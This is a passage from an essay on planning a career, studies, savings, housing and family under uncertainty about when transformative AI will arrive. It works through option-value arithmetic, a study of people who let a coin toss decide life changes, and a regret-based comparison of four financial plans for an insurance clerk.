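The first test goes out of date fastest. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours said AI could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour, and advised readers to rely on long, messy projects with no clear right answer. In November 2026, METR reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ..." that public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. A computer or an expert can check the answers to those tasks, so messy projects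 may still be harder. But a student choosing a three-year course has to guess what AI will find hard when they graduate.

In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, Todd also recommended work in which customers value the human touch, such as caring for people. However, this preference protects a job only if customers will pay for it. Todd pointed out in his earlier article that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding but usually play a recording because it is so much cheaper.

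### Whether an office worker should become a plumber

Todd told Qureshi that it makes little sense for a college student who could become a consultant to learn a manual trade instead. People often recommend trades because robots lag behind AI that works on a screen, but consultants still earn far more than plumbers, and the gap could take a long time to close even if office pay fell and plumbers' pay rose. Todd would steer that student towards office work that is harder for AI to do, such as managing people.

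Suppose the office job pays $90,000 and plumbing pays $60,000. If office pay falls by 3% a year and plumbers' pay rises by 3%, the plumber earns more from the eighth year, but doesn't catch up in total earnings until the fifteenth. If office pay instead falls by 10% a year, the plumber earns more from the fifth year and catches up in the eighth. These figures leave out the cost of training for either job. Todd's argument is therefore good if office pay falls slowly but much weaker if it falls quickly.

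It also assumes the student will get the office job. Employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of other young workers. If a student has a two in three chance of the $90,000 job and would otherwise earn $40,000, the figure to compare with a plumber's pay is the average, about $73,000.

Plumbers have some protection from automation. Todd estimates that automating all manual work would take about a billion robots, while factories were making only millions in 2025. But plumbers would face more competition if thousands of displaced office workers retrained at once. Todd thinks people who were already undecided between college and a trade now have more reason to choose the trade than they used to.

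### When general skills lose value together

The usual advice to build general skills assumes that a person who loses one job can use the same skills in another. That was a good assumption when each machine did one kind of work. A power loom could weave cloth but couldn't keep accounts, so a weaver who was good with numbers could look for work as a bookkeeper. An AI model that can write a clear report for an insurer can also write one for a hospital, so a report writer who loses a job at the first may not find one at the second.

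Suppose a skill qualifies someone for five occupations, and each has a 30% chance of disappearing within ten years. If the risks are unrelated, the chance of losing all five is only 0.2%. If 25 of those 30 percentage points instead come from the shared risk that AI learns the skill itself, the chance of losing all five is about 25%, even though each occupation is still just as likely to disappear.

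Programming has been one of the most transferable skills of the past few decades. When Apple announced that it would no longer support Adobe Flash, demand for Flash programmers collapsed. A study that Deming and Noray cite found that their wages didn't suffer, because they quickly learned other tools. Employers still needed people to write software in those tools. AI can now write code in all the popular languages, so programmers can no longer avoid competing with it by switching languages.

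Even so, programmers as a group haven't lost their value. Todd said in May 2026 that engineers who review AI-written code were busier and more valuable than ever. AI has made code easier to produce, which makes it more useful to know what to build and to notice when the result is wrong. Experienced engineers can already do both, but beginners used to learn these skills by writing the simple code that AI now writes.

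The length of study therefore matters as much as the subject. Todd thinks it plausible that spending one or two months learning to code has become more valuable, because AI helps a beginner get much further, while spending years on it may have become less valuable. A shop owner who spends $1,000 on a short course and saves $200 a month by building their own stock system recovers the cost in five months. A student starting a four-year computing degree has to guess what employers will want from beginners in 2030. About a decade before Todd's article, 80,000 Hours told readers to learn programming and data science, just before demand rose sharply. Readers who did had years of good pay, even if the skill is now losing value.

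The objection is strongest for general skills that a person uses at a screen, such as drafting and routine analysis. The skills needed to win a client's trust or run a building crew also transfer between employers, and AI can't yet do either job alone. The ability to learn may be the most general skill. In the survey used by Hanushek and colleagues, men with a general education were more likely to have had job-related training in the past year (37% versus 30%). AI tutors could make retraining cheaper, but they would also help everyone else competing for the same jobs.

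It helps to consider separately whether a skill can move between employers and whether AI can do it. An electrician's training is useful to many employers and fairly hard to automate. Building spreadsheets is useful to most employers but easy for AI to copy. Knowing the quirks of one factory's old machines may be hard to automate, but it is worthless if the factory closes.

### Scoring a course in the four futures

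A course's score in each future is its extra pay per year, multiplied by the number of years that pay would last, minus the cost of the course. The number of years is the estimated time from now until the extra pay would end, minus the years of study. The table scores the three courses above, assuming that the extra pay ends five years from now in both early futures, 12 years from now in "Gradual" and 36 in "Late".

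| Course | Either early future | Gradual | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, full-time | $0 | $70,000 | $310,000 |
| Four years, full-time | −$120,000 | $160,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Two years of evenings | $18,000 | $88,000 | $328,000 |

For the person who put 10% on each early future and 40% on each of the others, the average gain is $488,000 from the four-year course and $170,000 from the evening course. The four-year course has the higher average gain until the combined probability of the two early futures reaches about 76%, if the rest is split evenly. But few degrees add $40,000 a year. If this one added only $13,600, the estimate used earlier for a bachelor's degree, its average gain would fall to about $60,000, well below the evening course's.

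The dollar figures need adjusting because money matters more in some futures than in others. In "Early without support", a graduate who had borrowed the $160,000 might be unable to pay for food or housing. Anyone who faces that risk should check the course against their minimum standard before looking at its average. In "Early, savings irrelevant", the debt hardly matters, but the student has spent most of their last ordinary years in class, which is a much smaller loss if they love the subject than if they are studying only for the salary.

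The score for "Gradual" depends most on what the student could do next. They can list a few other jobs that use the same tasks, then cross out any that the same AI system would probably take over. If a remaining job would preserve half the evening student's extra pay from year 12 to year 36, it adds $120,000 to the score, more than the $88,000 the course earns before the occupation it first led to declines.

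## Deciding which commitments to postpone

These scores assume that the student enrols now. The student could instead wait a year to see what happens to AI, as could someone about to buy a house or have a child. Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when you know more. But waiting has drawbacks, and people who postpone some commitments may lose the chance to make them.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a book about how firms decide when to buy equipment, hire people or develop a product. *Beyond Puts and Calls* explains that the theory applies to irreversible decisions that people can postpone and whose results are uncertain. One of its household examples is whether to default on a mortgage now or wait to see if the property loses more value.

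All three conditions matter. There is no need to wait a year before joining a gym if you can cancel next month, and no point in waiting for information about something already certain. When all three hold, committing today gives up the option to wait, so even a worthwhile commitment can be worth postponing.

### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose long training scores 100 if AI arrives late and −40 if it arrives early, compared with 0 for not training. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of early AI would average 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 40 = 44 by committing now. Waiting a year lowers their score by 10 points whenever AI arrives, perhaps because they spend that year in a job they want to leave.

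If they learn during the year whether AI will be late, they train only if it will be, and average 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, where the 10 is what they lose by waiting. If they learn nothing, they train anyway, a year later, and average 34. If the chance of learning the answer is r, waiting averages 34 + 16r, which exceeds the 44 from training now only if r is above 62.5%.

Economists measure the value of an option in more than one way. Traeger explains in *What's the Option?* that "quasi-option value" is the value of learning to someone who has kept the option open. Here it is 50 − 34, or 16 points. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from keeping the option open, here 50 − 44, or 6 points. People who count the 16 points but ignore the 10 they give up to keep the option open will wait too often.

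The answer also depends on the chance of early AI. The person who put 20% on the two early futures would average 72 by committing now. Waiting would give them 70 even if the year were certain to settle the question, so they should commit now. If they put 60% on those futures, committing now would average only 16, and waiting would be better if the year had more than about a 42% chance of settling the question.

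### How much you can learn in a year

If Ord is right in the Forethought essay that the uncertainty will probably last until the events are happening, waiting a year will settle very little. At the 4.4% yearly chance used earlier, the probability that AI has arrived reaches 40% only after about 11 years. If nothing short of AI's arrival would settle the question, waiting a year would save the person an average of 40 × 4.4%, or about 1.8 points, but lose them 10.

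Evidence can shift the odds long before AI arrives, as it did in November 2026. But new odds are useful only if they change the decision, and in this example training is the better choice unless the chance of early AI is above 71%. Suppose a year of news will move the person's estimate from 40% to 20% or 60%. They would train in both cases, so the news is worth nothing. Even if the news will move their estimate to 20% or 80%, waiting is worth only 38, because they would still train two times in three.

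A person can also keep waiting. They lose another 10 points for each year the question stays unsettled, so after five years they have lost 50, which is more than the training was worth at the start.

Ord's point is about when transformative AI will arrive, but people can often get answers to narrower questions much sooner. A nurse may find out by June whether the hospital will fund a specialist post, and a tenant may know by spring whether their employer is closing the local office. It is easier to justify postponing a commitment for an answer expected by a known date than until it becomes clear when transformative AI will arrive.

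### Starting a course to find out whether to finish it

Most courses let people leave early, an option the example leaves out. Suppose leaving after the first year means losing 15 points instead of 40. If that year settles the question, starting now averages 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 15 = 54, against 50 for waiting. If it doesn't, starting now is worth 44 and waiting 34. Starting now is better in both cases, and waiting could be better only if leaving after a year meant losing more than 25 points.

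Students also learn things by taking a course that they can't learn by postponing it. Stange's *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment* reports that, among American men, lifetime earnings minus tuition were much higher for those with four years of college but no higher for those with one, two or three. Yet 28% of high school graduates had started college and left before finishing the fourth year. Stange's explanation is that many of them enrolled because college might suit them and left when they found it didn't.

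In a simplified version of the model, a student enrols if

x + E[max(0, y)] > 0

where x is the net return to the first half of college, y is the net return to the second half, and E means the average over the values y might take. The student learns y only by enrolling. Suppose the first half costs 10 and the second half is equally likely to bring a gain or a loss of 40. Someone who had to commit to the whole degree would lose 10 on average and stay away. Someone free to leave halfway would gain 0.5 × 40 − 10, or 10.

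If the second half could bring a gain or loss of 60 instead, the same student would gain 20. *University Dropout Problems and Solutions* (Bertola, 2022) finds more generally that greater uncertainty makes it more valuable to enrol with the option to drop out. AI could therefore strengthen the case for starting a course that is easy to leave, if it makes the rewards less certain without lowering their average.

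Stange fitted a fuller model to the college records of a group of American men, then simulated their choices when they could decide each year whether to continue and when they had to commit before enrolling. The average high school graduate would have paid $14,900 in 1992 dollars (roughly $35,000 today) to be able to decide year by year, or 14% of the total value of being able to go to college.

Students expecting middling grades gained the most, up to $25,000 in 1992 dollars, because they were the least sure whether they should finish. The weakest students gained about $300, since hardly anything they learned would have made college worthwhile. About 60% of the total value came from what students learned in the first year.

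These estimates depend on a model that assumes students can borrow freely. The model also overstates how much students learned if they knew more about their future grades than the records show. The men were also learning about their ability, their tastes and the jobs open to them, at a time when AI didn't threaten graduate work. A student today can follow news about AI equally well in or out of college. But a year outside won't show them whether they are good at chemistry, so if that is their main doubt, they have a reason to enroll.

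A cheaper first step makes the option more valuable. *Option Value and Transitions in a Model of Postsecondary Education* treats American two-year colleges as a first step from which students can move to harder and more rewarding colleges. It estimates that abolishing academic two-year colleges would cut total enrolment by 6%.

### Cheap and expensive ways to keep an option

| Option | Cheap way to keep it | Expensive way to keep it |
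|---|---|---|
| Going back to a job | Unpaid leave with a written right to return | Staying for years without trying anything else |
| Going to university | Deferring entry for a year | Taking a second degree in case the first loses its value |
| Changing occupation | Evening or part-time study | Leaving work for a full-time course you may not use |
| Moving to another city | Renting on a one-year lease | Paying for a home in both cities |

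Deferring entry may cost little in fees, but it delays the higher pay. For the one-year course in the previous section, a year's delay reduces the gain by $10,000, which is a seventh of the gain in "Gradual" and about 3% of it in "Late". Part-time study avoids much of this problem because the student has already begun.

Whether renting before you buy saves money depends on how likely you are to move. Suppose a $400,000 house costs $8,000 in fees to buy and $24,000 to sell, and renting a similar one costs $300 a month more than an owner would pay in interest, tax and upkeep. Renting for two years first costs an extra $7,200 but saves $32,000 in fees if you have to move in that time, so it is worthwhile if the chance of moving is above about 23%. If a job loss that forced you to move would probably coincide with a 15% fall in local house prices, the threshold drops to about 8%. The calculation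 leaves out the possibility that prices rise while you rent.

### The case against keeping options open

Mihir Desai, an economist at Harvard Business School, thinks some people become so fond of having options that they never use them. Financiers like options because they limit the possible loss but not the possible gain. Money for the Rest of Us, an investing podcast, retells Aristotle's story of the philosopher Thales, who paid small deposits one winter for the right to use the local olive presses. When a large harvest came, Thales rented them out at a high price. A poor harvest would have cost him only the deposits, but he made his money by using the right he had bought.

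In *The Wisdom of Finance* (2017), Desai argues that this way of thinking makes every commitment look like a loss of future choices. People in finance call marriage "the death of optionality", and Desai warns that preserving choices can leave someone unable to make them. His main example, according to a review in ThePrint, is the indecisive hero of Saul Bellow's novel *Seize the Day*. *The problem with optionality*, a Rad Awakenings podcast interview, summarizes the complaint as professionals "collecting options" and forgetting that options work only for people who take risks.

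Commitments can also help people do what they already want to. Desai, interviewed in *Finance meets humanities — really* (Laidler, 2017), compares them to company debt, which restrains managers who might otherwise waste money. A monthly mortgage payment can do the same for someone who would never save the money voluntarily.

Other gains come only after years of sticking with something. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to help people give more to the world's poorest. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord believes they have done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. He also hesitated to begin *The Precipice* because AI might arrive too soon, and is now very glad he wrote it. Both projects succeeded, and someone whose charity folded after ten years might draw a different lesson. Still, a friendship or a craft also takes years to reach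 its best, so a person who postpones it should count the lost years as a drawback of waiting.

AI gives a further reason to doubt that options will keep their value. The option to choose a career in 2035, for example, is worth little if hardly anybody is hiring then. In *thoughts on the eve of agi* (2025), a computer science and mathematics student describes wanting to build up wealth first and decide later what to do with it. The student concludes that in most long-run futures they will have far fewer options whatever they do, so they should work out now what they want. But the student's plan was to meet more people, try more things and study more subjects, which falls short of a commitment.

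### Levitt's coin-toss experiment

In *Heads or Tails* (2016), the economist Steven Levitt tested whether people who can't decide are too slow to change. He used a website, launched in January 2013, where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. They chose a question, such as "Should I quit my job?", and rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. Levitt surveyed them after two and six months. About 30% also named a friend or relative who could check their answers.

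The site produced 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 1,203 about going back to school. On important questions like these, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people who got tails.

Levitt compared people by how the coin had landed, which was random. Comparing them by whether they had changed would be misleading, because younger people, for example, were more likely to change. He then divided the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who had changed. If people who got heads were 0.2 points happier on average and 11% of them had changed because of the coin, each of those changes would have added about 1.8 points.

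At two months, Levitt found no clear effect on happiness. At six months, making an important change raised happiness by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Smaller changes, such as dyeing one's hair, made no measurable difference. In the published version, Levitt (2021) adds that people told to make an important change were more satisfied with their decisions.

Levitt recruited most of the volunteers through media linked to *Freakonomics*, his popular economics series, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also undecided enough to consult a coin, so the results don't apply to someone with a strong reason not to make a change. Many never completed the later survey. People who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to complete it, but Levitt found no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to do so, which would have been a more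 serious problem.

The experiment is weaker evidence about making long commitments, because the clearest gains for individual questions came from quitting a job and breaking up, which both end one. Only 415 tosses were about having a child and 220 about proposing, too few to conclude much. Levitt left "Should I rent or buy?" out of the happiness analysis because neither answer was clearly the status quo. Someone who feels better six months after resigning may still regret it years later, especially if hiring in their field has collapsed. The results support acting sooner if you are evenly torn and could recover from a mistake.

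### Homes, debt, marriage and children

People lose very different things by postponing a house, a wedding or a baby, yet they often postpone all three together, as if each depended on the same news about AI.

A buyer can reduce the risk of a forced sale without postponing the purchase, by choosing a cheaper house or one that would be easy to let. Waiting does little harm if they can rent somewhere they like, but more if their children have to change schools every time a landlord sells.

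Borrowing is usually worth postponing when it pays for something that will still be available later, such as a new kitchen. But Desai points out that borrowing also lets people live in a house or get an education they couldn't otherwise afford. A loan for a short nursing course may give a 30-year-old more options than it removes. A car loan mostly removes options, because the payments continue even if the borrower's income stops, and the car loses value each year.

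Uncertainty about AI is a weak reason to postpone marriage. A couple won't learn from news about AI whether they suit each other, and a second income is one of the best protections if one of them loses a job. Divorce can be expensive and painful, but the chance of it depends mostly on the couple. They can also marry cheaply now and put off the cost of a party until later.

*Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities* (Kearney, Wilson and Barson, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 8,000 American adults. Among those aged 25 to 34 who had never married and had no children, most wanted to marry but few felt any urgency. People who wanted children felt more urgency, with good reason, since most of them need to find a partner first and that can take years.

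Waiting for security can rule out having children. In a United Nations survey of more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39, 88% said they would need financial security to feel ready for parenthood and 87% said they would need stable employment, according to Xinhua's *Young people willing to marry and have children if affordable* (2026). Someone who is 30 at the start of the fifteen-year "Gradual" future and waits for stable employment could be 45 before they feel ready.

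A couple who want two children three years apart have even less time. If they start at 34, they will be about 38 when they try for the second, or about 42 if they first wait four years for the future of AI to become clearer. They can use a short delay to move somewhere cheaper or build up savings they can easily access, and they can set an end date for those preparations, but the uncertainty about AI may continue indefinitely.

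Waiting may not tell people how much they would value being parents. The childless adults in Kearney and colleagues' survey expected a good relationship, a good career, money and a home to add much more to their satisfaction with life than children would. Adults who had married and had children rated children as a benefit. Kearney and colleagues can't tell whether parents felt that way before having children or only afterward. If parenthood changes what people value, a childless person can't learn by waiting how they would feel as a parent. But a child is the hardest commitment to undo, so none of this is a reason for someone who doesn't want children to have one.

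### A test for each commitment

Before postponing a commitment, a person can ask what it would cost to undo, what they will learn and by when, and what the delay will destroy. If the commitment is worth making on today's odds, postponing it pays when

r × p × L > D

where L is the loss from having to undo it, p is the chance of wanting to, r is the chance of finding that out during the delay, and D is the cost of the delay. In the training example, L is 40, p is 40% and D is 10, which gives the threshold of 62.5% for r.

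| Commitment | What undoing it costs | What you could learn, and when | What delay destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year degree | Fees and lost pay so far | Whether the subject suits you, mostly in the first year of study | A year of higher pay |
| House | Fees of about $32,000 in the example, plus any fall in price | Whether your job is safe, perhaps after the next round of cuts | Time in a settled home, and any rise in prices |
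| Loan for a car or kitchen | Interest and the item's fall in value | Whether your income is secure, perhaps within a year | Usually very little |
| Marriage | Legal costs, divided property and grief | Whether you suit each other, by spending time together | Years together, and perhaps the partner |
| Child | You can't undo it | Little about AI that would change most people's minds | Perhaps the chance to have one |

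People can't put a dollar figure on every entry, but they can often see that r is close to zero. If they can't name anything they expect to learn, or a date by which they expect to learn it, they lose something by waiting and gain nothing.

Suppose a couple aged 35 want a child and a larger house, and one of them works for a firm that will announce job cuts next autumn. They could try for the child now and rent until the announcement. If that job is cut, they will have a baby and a lease they can leave, instead of a mortgage they need both salaries to pay.

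## A worked comparison of four plans

Saving, studying and paying for a home all come out of the same pay, so at some point the couple has to compare whole plans instead of deciding about the child and the house one at a time.

Our example is a 28-year-old American who processes insurance claims, rents alone and has no savings or debts. They take home $4,000 a month and spend $2,500 on essentials. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates 356 occupations by how exposed the work is to language models and how well the workers could cope with losing their jobs. The second rating combines savings, transferable skills, age and the density of local jobs. Claims clerks are in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, and the average clerk is better placed to cope than only 30% of American workers. This clerk is young, which helps, but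 has no savings.

The clerk is considering four plans for the remaining $1,500 a month. They could carry on as usual, paying into a pension, spending the rest and taking on a long mortgage when a bank will lend. They could act as if transformative AI is imminent, stop saving and studying, and borrow to spend. They could save everything. Or they could follow a mixed plan, taking the employer's pension match, building an accessible reserve, learning general skills while employed and keeping their commitments reversible.

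| Plan | Early without support | Early, savings irrelevant | Gradual | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 30 | 80 | 60 | 95 |
| Act as if AI is imminent | 10 | 90 | 25 | 20 |
| Save everything | 60 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Mixed | 50 | 85 | 75 | 85 |

The scores are invented. Each sums up how well the clerk's life goes, both before and after AI arrives. A reader who disagrees with a score can change it and repeat the arithmetic.

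### Where the scores come from

Carrying on as usual does best in "Late", where the pension has nearly forty years to grow. In "Early without support", most of the clerk's money is locked away or tied up in a flat they may have to sell at a loss. In "Gradual", they have some savings but no training for another job. If savings become irrelevant, they have wasted some pension payments but otherwise lived normally.

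Someone who acts as if AI is imminent enjoys more of their money before savings become irrelevant. That plan gets 90 instead of 100 because some loans fall due first, and because spending tends to become less enjoyable over the years. In "Early without support", the clerk's pay stops while they still owe money. In the two slower futures, they spend years repaying debts and reach old age with little saved. "Late" is slightly worse because AI lowers prices less.

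Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, calls large savings critical as a buffer against a collapse in wages. If the clerk saves the full $1,500 a month for five years, they have $90,000 before any investment return, enough for three years of essentials. The plan therefore scores 60 in "Early without support", the highest in that column, but no higher because the money would eventually run out. In a discussion of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, one participant doubts that most readers have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives. Saving everything also means living on little more than essentials for five years or more, which lowers the plan's other scores.

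Under the mixed plan, the clerk might put $200 a month towards the match, $500 towards a two-year evening course and $400 into the reserve, and keep $400 to enjoy. When the course ends, its $500 also goes into the reserve. The reserve reaches $9,600 after two years, enough for nearly four months of essentials, and $42,000 after five years, enough for nearly 17 months. The clerk gives up some pension growth and some evenings, so in "Late" the plan scores lower than carrying on as usual. It does best in "Gradual", where the clerk can live on the reserve while using the new skills to change jobs.

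### Regrets and averages

No plan is at least as good as another in every future, so the clerk can't discard any of them at the start. The best available scores are 60, 90, 75 and 95, which give these regrets:

| Plan | Early without support | Early, savings irrelevant | Gradual | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 30 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Act as if AI is imminent | 50 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
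| Save everything | 0 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Mixed | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax regret selects the mixed plan because its largest regret is the smallest of the four. Acting as if AI is imminent would also fail a minimum standard of 20 points, because it scores 10 in "Early without support" and another plan could have avoided that score. If the clerk removes that plan, the best score in "Early, savings irrelevant" falls to 85, but the other plans' largest regrets stay at 30, 25 and 10, so minimax regret still selects the mixed plan.

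To compare averages, suppose first that the clerk believes in early AI. They put 20% on "Early without support", 40% on "Early, savings irrelevant", 30% on "Gradual" and 10% on "Late". The mixed plan averages

0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 85 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.1 × 85 = 75

Saving everything averages 66.5, carrying on as usual 65.5, and acting as if AI is imminent 47.5. Living as if savings are certain to become irrelevant does worst, even for someone who thinks that is the most likely of the possible outcomes.

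Anderson and Zachary point out that ranking plans by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by average result. The believer's average regret under the mixed plan is 5 points, so knowing which future was coming and always choosing the best plan for it would raise the average result by only 5 points, to 80.

A doubter might put 5% on each of the two early futures, 30% on "Gradual" and 60% on "Late". Carrying on as usual then averages 80.5, the mixed plan 80.25, saving everything 68 and acting as if AI is imminent 24.5. Carrying on as usual comes out ahead by only a quarter of a point, too little to rely on when the scores are guesses. Moving one percentage point from "Late" to "Gradual" produces a tie. If the other three futures stay in the same proportions to one another, carrying on as usual is best when "Late" has more than about a 59% chance.

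The person who gave each early future a 10% probability and each of the others 40% would average 77.5 under the mixed plan and 73 by carrying on as usual.

Someone with no view about the odds might treat all four futures as equally likely, a rule called the principle of insufficient reason. The mixed plan then averages 73.75, while carrying on as usual and saving everything each average 66.25. But the result depends on how the person divides up the future. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, says that a rule for complete ignorance should give the same choice if someone splits one future into several identical ones. Equal weighting fails this requirement. If the clerk split "Late" into five versions with the same scores, carrying on as usual would move ahead of the mixed plan, 80.6 to 79.4, although the regrets would stay the same.

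### How sure a person must be to stop preparing

Acting as if AI is imminent beats the mixed plan only in "Early, savings irrelevant", and only by 5 points. It is 40 points behind in "Early without support", 50 behind in "Gradual" and 65 behind in "Late". If p is the chance that savings become irrelevant early and all the remaining probability is on "Early without support", it has the higher average when

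5p > 40(1 − p)

so p must be above 40/45, or about 89%. Putting the rest on "Early without support" is the most favorable case for it. If the rest goes on "Late", p must be above 93%.

The clerk might object that 90 is too low a score for how good those last years could be. If the score were 100, acting as if AI is imminent would lead by 15 points in that future, and the threshold would fall to about 73%. That still requires a lot of confidence in one particular kind of early arrival, and a timeline alone can't justify that confidence.

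*On “prepping” personal households for AI doom scenarios* describes a milder way to act on a short timeline, which is to live as if one had terminal cancer but valued a stable household. A person keeps the house and job, spends some or all of their retirement money on experiences, and then commits further or pulls back as they learn more. If this plan scored 25, 88, 50 and 60 for the clerk, its largest regret would be 35 instead of 75, and the believer would average 61.2. The plan avoids most of the damage from borrowing but still does worse than carrying on as usual by both measures.

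### Adding the same amount to every plan

The scores of 70 to 90 in "Early, savings irrelevant" are based on the assumption that everyone shares in plenty. If the clerk decided this future meant extinction, they might take 80 points off every plan, leaving 0, 10, −10 and 5. The gaps between the plans would stay the same, because they come from how the clerk spent the years before AI arrived.

The regrets wouldn't change either, as with the state pension in the earlier example. Each of the believer's averages would fall by 0.4 × 80, or 32 points, so their order would stay the same. In general, adding k to every score in a future with probability p raises every plan's average by pk and leaves every regret unchanged. Maskin calls this property column linearity and credits it to the mathematician John Milnor.

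Maximin lacks this property. With the original scores, maximin chooses saving everything, whose worst score is 60. After the clerk takes off 80 points, the worst scores are 0 for carrying on as usual, 10 for acting as if AI is imminent, −10 for saving everything and 5 for the mixed plan. Maximin now chooses acting as if AI is imminent, although the clerk has learned nothing that makes borrowing to spend a better idea.

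Adding a constant to every plan's score is appropriate only if the change affects all the plans equally. If wealth decided who got life-extending treatment first, savers would gain more than borrowers. Paying everyone an extra $1,000 a month in "Early without support" would also affect the plans unequally, because it would add more points for a clerk with debts than for one with $90,000. The regrets in that column would therefore shrink.

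The choice can change if the gaps between plans matter more in one future than in another. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, note that minimax regret uses differences within each future but still requires a person to compare those differences across futures. The clerk has to decide whether losing 10 points in "Early without support", where they might be struggling to pay rent, is no worse than losing 10 in "Late". If they multiply the gaps in the "Early without support" column by more than 2.5, the mixed plan's regret there exceeds 25 and minimax regret switches to saving everything. The believer's averages also switch if the multiplier exceeds 5.25.

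### Whether the scoring favors the mixed plan

One objection is that the mixed plan wins because whoever scored it was too generous. It combines parts of the other plans, and people who design a compromise are likely to favor it.

The mixed plan's four scores can each fall by 15 points before it ties with saving everything on largest regret. Its scores would then be 35, 70, 60 and 70, and both plans would have a largest regret of 25. Smaller falls would erase its lead in the averages. For the believer, it ties with saving everything after a fall of 8.5 points. For someone who gives each early future a 10% chance, it ties with carrying on as usual after a fall of 4.5 points.

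We can also test the doubtful scores separately. If AI took the clerk's job after two years, someone who had saved everything would have $36,000, enough for more than 14 months of essentials, while the mixed plan's reserve would last less than four. The 10-point gap between them may be too small. But the mixed plan's score in "Early without support" could fall from 50 to 35 before the plan lost its lead on largest regret. There is also some reason not to widen the gap too much, since savings would give the clerk more time to find work but perhaps not a better job. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer but didn't noticeably raise their new wages.

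The mixed plan's score of 75 in "Gradual" depends partly on how useful the course is. Manning and Aguirre also cite research in which a 10-percentage-point increase in skill transferability was associated with earnings losses only 1 to 4% smaller after displacement. If the course adds so little that the mixed plan scores 65 in "Gradual", the same as saving everything, the plan's largest regret is still 10 and the believer still averages 72. But the person who put 40% on "Gradual" would average 73.5, only half a point more than by carrying on as usual. The doubter would have a clearer reason to carry on as usual, which would beat the mixed plan by 3.25 points. So for people who expect AI to arrive gradually or late, the case for the mixed plan depends heavily on choosing a useful course.

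Adding a plan could also change the result, so the clerk should list only plans they might follow. Todd suggests that long-term, fixed-rate debt and targeted investments might pay off in a boom driven by AI. Suppose borrowing to invest like this scored 80, 85, 50 and 40. The mixed plan would then fall 30 points short of the best score in "Early without support", and saving everything would have the lowest maximum regret, at 25. For the believer, the mixed plan would still have the highest average, by 75 to 69.

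The clerk could reduce their own bias by asking a friend who disagrees with them about AI to fill in the table independently. If the friend's scores lead to the same plan, the choice is safer. If they don't, the clerk can look into the scores that differ most.

### How age, children and money change the scores

For a 19-year-old student, acting as if AI is imminent scores even lower in "Late", because dropping out of a degree could reduce their pay for more than forty years. Carrying on as usual becomes riskier in "Early without support" and "Gradual" if the degree leads to an occupation that has stopped hiring beginners.

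Saving everything loses the most points for a student, who has little income to save and might have to give up studying to earn more. According to the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, 37% of American adults under 30 had set aside three months of expenses in 2025, compared with 71% of those aged 60 and over. If saving everything scores 20 points less for the student in every future, its largest regret rises from 25 to 45. The largest regret from carrying on as usual falls to 20, because the best score in "Early without support" is now the mixed plan's 50. The mixed plan's largest regret stays at 10. For a student with no employer match, the mixed plan means choosing a course they can leave or switch, living cheaply and doing some paid work.

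A 50-year-old parent has less time to recover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) found that, among people who had lost long-held jobs, those aged 55 to 64 were 19 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 25 to 54. Today's 50-year-old will enter the older group by the end of 2031, just as the two early futures end. Manning and Aguirre also cite evidence that older people who lose jobs are less likely to retrain, move or change occupation. The parent should therefore lower every plan's score in "Early without support", especially for plans that leave them heavily in debt.

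If children raised the clerk's essential spending to $5,600 a month, the $42,000 reserve would last seven and a half months instead of nearly 17. A parent might also decide that a lost point in "Early without support" matters three times as much when children share the hardship. Minimax regret would then favor saving everything, since the mixed plan's regret in that column would be 30. But saving everything could mean missing out on things the family would have done together in the children's last years at home. If that takes 15 points off its score in the other three futures, its largest regret rises to 40 and minimax regret favors the mixed plan again. Instead of choosing between the two plans, the parent could keep the family holiday and cut other spending to add more to the reserve.

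Carrying on as usual can also become more attractive with age. The parent can draw their pension sooner than the clerk, so it helps them more if transformative AI arrives early. They will also retire sooner, which moves some probability from "Gradual" to "Late". A parent with a small mortgage and a good pension may need to change very little. The evening course would still earn back its $12,000 cost in a little over a year, but the extra pay would last at most about 13 years before the parent retires at 65, compared with 35 for the clerk.

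Someone with no spare income can't follow the plan of saving everything. The Federal Reserve found that 86% of people who always had money left at the end of the month had three months' savings, compared with 13% of those who never had money left. Twelve percent of all adults couldn't have paid an unexpected $400 bill by any means. Contributing enough to get the full employer match could leave a person with no spare income short of rent, so their mixed plan has to start with steps that cost almost nothing, such as avoiding new debt, looking for free training during paid hours and finding out in advance which benefits they could claim.

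*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* recommends preparations that are cheap, broadly useful, and don't depend on predicting exactly what will happen. It suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds, which may still be too much for someone in this position. The first $100 they save would probably help them more than the hundredth $100 would help the clerk.

The mixed plan might score only 35 for them in "Early without support". If no other plan they can afford does better, their regret there is zero, although they could still lose their home. A public benefit or help from relatives could do far more for them than switching plans.

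## Reviewing the plan as evidence arrives

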